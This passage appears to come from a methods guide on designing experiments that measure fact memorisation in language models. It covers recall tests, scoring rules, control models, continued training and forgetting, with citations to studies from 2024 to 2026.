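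Each random seed should change the facts and their order as well as the model's initial weights. Lu and Zhang used the same facts in the same order in every run, so the differences between their seeds do not show how much the results depend on the choice of facts or their order.

### Five tests

The first test uses a **trained wording** and asks the model to complete a sentence from the biographies. *Adaptive-Depth Is a Finishing Stage* (2026) counts a fact as recalled only if the model gives the exact answer in at least four of five wordings, so a lucky guess is unlikely to count. The researcher should also record the loss on the answer to detect partial learning.

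The best **new wording** for testing a fact is a sentence pattern that appeared in training for other people but never for this person. *Facts in Stats* (2025) tests facts this way. If the pattern never appeared in training, the model might answer wrongly just because it misinterpreted the question. With 50 patterns per attribute, 40 could be used for training and 10 for testing, with a different split for each person.

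A **reversed question** gives the details and asks for the name. About 170 of the 34,000 people share each birth city, so the question must also give the birth date, which leaves only one match for nearly everyone. The biographies must put the name first, except in some sentences about a small group of people, which should put it last to check that the model can answer reversed questions when it has seen that order.

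The biographies can also test **two-step inference**. For a tenth of the people, the researcher leaves out the sentence about the city where they work, then gives the model only a name and asks for the city. The model has to recall the person's employer and then the employer's headquarters. The other biographies give many examples of the link between employer and city, with over a hundred people at each company. The test should count only people whose employer the model can recall, because otherwise it would mix failures of memory with failures of inference.

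The last test measures **loss on general text**, using web pages that contain no biographies. It shows whether learning the facts made the model worse at ordinary language, and whether the run went wrong in some other way.

The scoring rule can determine which model appears to memorise more. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026), von Arx and Dieudonné trained two models with 3 billion parameters on about 103 billion tokens each. They trained one on text in the usual order and the other often on passages with the middle moved to the end, so that it learned to fill gaps. Both models' training data included the same book excerpts, in 12 groups of 2,810 excerpts that appeared between 1 and 128 times.

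The researchers used a model trained only on web text to score 128,003 excerpts, then removed duplicates and excerpts that were garbled or too familiar. They divided the remaining 33,720 into groups that were about equally hard to predict, so a difference between groups should come from the number of exposures.

The ordinary model memorised 3,279 passages and the gap-filling model 2,230 on a strict test of exact continuation, but the gap-filling model scored slightly higher on a looser measure of overlapping words. When the researchers repeated the comparison with 1-billion-parameter models, exact continuations were too rare to compare, so they had to rely on the looser measure. A study across model sizes needs at least one measure on which its smallest model scores above zero.

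### Adding facts to a finished model

Starting from a model someone else has trained takes less compute than training one from scratch, and it shows how a capable model learns new facts. But the researcher can't choose the model's earlier training, which affects how quickly it learns. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) continued training Pythia models from three points in their original training, repeating new passages at fixed intervals. Models that started from a later point memorised longer stretches, even when the words were in random order.

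Chang and colleagues found no such gain in OLMo between 170 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. The results are compatible, because the latest starting point in the Pythia experiment came after about 170 billion tokens, and most of the improvement may happen before then. Comparing finished models of different sizes is therefore safest within a family like Pythia, whose members all trained on the same text.

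Each experiment also needs a control model that continues training from the same point without the new facts. Huang, Yang and Potts trained such a control. If the optimiser, the part of the training program that uses recent updates to set the size of the next one, starts afresh, the first few batches have an unusually large effect. To avoid this, they trained on ordinary text for a while before inserting the passages.

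A pretrained model may know some of the answers, so the researcher has to test it before training it further. Borkar and colleagues removed every passage that the original model could already reproduce, since they wanted to predict only what further training would make it memorise. They also removed near-duplicates from their classifier's data.

Counting exact copies underestimates how often a piece of text appears in training. Borkar and colleagues compared memorised passages with others that were about equally easy for the original model to predict and to learn from a single update. In most collections, the memorised passages shared far more eight-token sequences with the rest of the new training data. Among mathematical passages that were quick to learn, the median number of matches was about 4,700 for memorised passages and 35 for the others.

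They also tested whether their classifier identified the right passages. When they removed the 10% of code passages it rated most likely to be memorised and retrained the model, the share memorised fell from 3.72% to 1.87%. Removing a random 10% lowered it only to 3.65%. A study that removes or rewrites facts needs a random comparison like this one, because any removal also shortens training.

Training for more steps does not make up for a lack of varied wording. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught new facts to a model with 4 billion parameters by repeating a single statement of each. Increasing training from 24 to 192 steps did not improve the model's answers to questions that required using or combining the facts. The experiment trained only a small set of added parameters, a common way to save memory. In such a study, the size of the original model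 is a poor measure of the capacity for new facts, so the researcher should also report the number of trainable parameters.

Adding more documents also has diminishing returns. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, a model with 8 billion parameters accepted 8% of false facts after one document about each, 28% after 100, and 32% after 500.

Training on new facts can also disrupt recall of old ones, so the tests should include facts the model knew at the start. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a model on two sets of biographies and then only on biographies of new people. When the new answers overlapped with those of just one old set, recall of the other set collapsed, partly recovered and then slowly declined. The recovery happened without further exposure to those facts, so the model had not lost them during the collapse.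 When the new answers overlapped with both sets, recall of both declined slowly from the start.

A single test during the collapse would therefore greatly overstate how much the model had forgotten. The researcher should test the old facts several times, and draw the new answers from the same range as the old ones to make a collapse less likely.
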